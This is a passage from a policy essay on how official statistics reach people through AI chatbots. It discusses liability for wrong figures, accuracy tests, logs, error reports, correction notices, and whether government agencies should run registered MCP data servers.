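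The last person to handle a wrong figure can often stop it most easily. A reporter can look up an inflation rate in a minute, and an error they publish reaches thousands of readers instead of one. The UK Code now expects public bodies to take similar care with the numbers in their press releases and social media posts. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Public confidence and use of statistics* reports that OSR advised the Welsh Government to be open about which measure of apprenticeships it was using. Following the same advice would have caught the confusion of the two price indices. The argument is much weaker for private individuals. A tenant who has never heard of the Retail Prices Index has no reason to doubt the answer, and in *Moffatt* the tribunal did not expect a customer to double-check.

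A reasonable rule is that the organisation that gives a wrong figure should compensate the person who relied on it, and can then recover the money from a supplier that was at fault. Anyone who republishes the figure professionally should answer to their own audience. This is not yet clearly the law in any of the places discussed here.

### Tests, logs, reports and corrections

Mendoza and colleagues, who ran the US Digital Corps pilot, ask what should happen when a data server is inaccurate, who should correct it and how users should find out, but they leave these questions open. Four practical measures would partly answer them.

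The simplest option is for operators to publish accuracy tests. A test of 400 questions would measure an accuracy of 95 percent to within about 2 points. Running it would cost about $45 at 11 cents a question, the rate in Webb's census test. Preparing the answers would cost more. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every question, they would work 200 hours in total, though later runs could reuse most of that work. Mendoza and colleagues found the checking slow and manual even for a small set of questions. They also counted an answer as correct if the model reached it with a tool they had not intended. Other testers might not accept this, so operators would need to publish their scoring rules.

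Tests raise few privacy problems because staff can write the questions. A government agency that graded competing companies might favour some of them, so an independent body would be a better judge. A score also applies only to the model and server tested together, so it becomes out of date when the company changes the model.

Logs would let an operator find out what it told people. Each entry needs only the figure's provenance record and the time. At 500 bytes an entry, a million answers a day would come to about 180 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. Privacy is the serious objection, because questions about cancer survival or personal bankruptcies can reveal a lot about the person who asks. An operator could keep these entries separate from the conversations and delete the users' words before the entries. Statisticians could then check a sample of the figures without knowing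 who asked for them, although they would sometimes need the question to tell whether the chatbot had misread it.

Users also need a way to report a wrong figure. Offices have contact addresses and help desks, but their staff can do little about an answer they haven't seen. A button beside the number could send the operator the figure and its provenance record. The volume of reports would be a problem. If a chatbot gave 60,000 wrong figures a day and 1 percent of the people who received them complained, the operator would get 600 valid reports a day, more than three times what OSR handles in a year. Some users would also report correct figures they disliked. A program could rerun each query and group the complaints by series, so that staff looked only at the patterns. The operator would contact the office only when the office's data or descriptions seemed to be the cause.

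Correction notices are the hardest to get right. Statistical offices would have to publish machine-readable corrections that list the series, the period, and the old and new values. The chatbot company could then search its records for answers that used the old value and add a note to those conversations, without the office learning who had asked. But the company would have to keep a link between the figure and the user's account, which a more private log would remove. The best compromise may be to keep the link only in the user's saved history, so that deleting a conversation also ends the notices.

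Too many notices would also be useless, because people would stop reading them. Offices revise GDP growth repeatedly, and most users don't need to hear about a change of a tenth of a point. The Home Office's grades are a sensible model, with a notice only for errors that affect the conclusions. In the rent example there would be no official correction, because the ONS figure was right. The company would have to discover that its chatbot had confused the two indices, find the affected answers and tell the tenants itself. People who had read 4.0 percent in the news article would depend on the news site for a correction.

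All of these measures give statistical offices more influence over what chatbots say, and some people will reasonably worry that this amounts to policing speech. If somebody asks whether official inflation understates the costs of poor families, a good answer may include criticism of the official method, and no office should be able to have that criticism removed. As a safeguard, offices could be limited to correcting the numbers and definitions that chatbots attribute to them. But that rule would not have covered the chart of new homes, which was misleading even though every number in it was right.

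A better safeguard is to let statistical offices comment on anything but give them no power to compel, as the UN principles do. OSR adds two useful limits. It is separate from the departments whose figures it defends, and before elections it is likely to intervene publicly only if a claim is materially wrong or misleading enough to affect the debate significantly.

### Who should run official servers

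Mendoza and colleagues want agencies to build their own MCP servers, partly because other people have already built unofficial ones. They found several for US census data and one for federal spending. The developers of these servers may not know about quirks such as the two-year lag in the county health estimates. An agency's data specialists know about them, and its help desk knows which mistakes users make. The team also warns of attackers who give a malicious server the same tool names as a genuine one to divert requests to it.

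Their remedy is a central registry of official servers, perhaps on Data.gov, the government's catalogue of datasets. The registry would list a server only after accuracy tests and a security review, and would publish the test results. Each agency would keep its own list, and the central registry would combine these lists. The team would also publish the code so that outsiders could inspect and improve it.

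The main cost is staff. Every dataset needs people to build and test its server, and the registry needs a central team, which could become a bottleneck if it had to approve every change. A small statistical office might do better to share a server with others, which the common SDMX format makes easier. Privacy is a smaller problem than with chat logs because the server never receives the conversation. If the request comes from the chatbot company's computers, the agency doesn't have to learn who asked.

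Some data owners would rather not build servers, because their data were not designed for language models and a server might encourage misuse. Mendoza and colleagues share the concern about misuse, but reply that people are already asking chatbots for these figures. The OECD also worries about access, because official figures are free but the best ways of reaching them are moving into paid AI products. An official server that any chatbot can use would help, though companies could still choose not to connect it for people who don't pay.

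The strongest objection is that a government with influence over the office that runs the official server could remove a statistic it disliked or change how the server described it. Every chatbot that relied on the server would then pass on the change. This is a good reason to keep independent servers and archives of old releases, and to use the registry only to label official servers, not to require other servers to have a licence.

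The case for official servers is still stronger, because someone is then responsible for each part of the work. If the server returns a wrong value, the agency has to correct it as it would an error in a published table. If the model requests the wrong series or misdescribes the result, the company that runs the chatbot is at fault. A volunteer who publishes a free server has no comparable duty, and the EU's product liability rules exempt free, open-source software developed outside a business.
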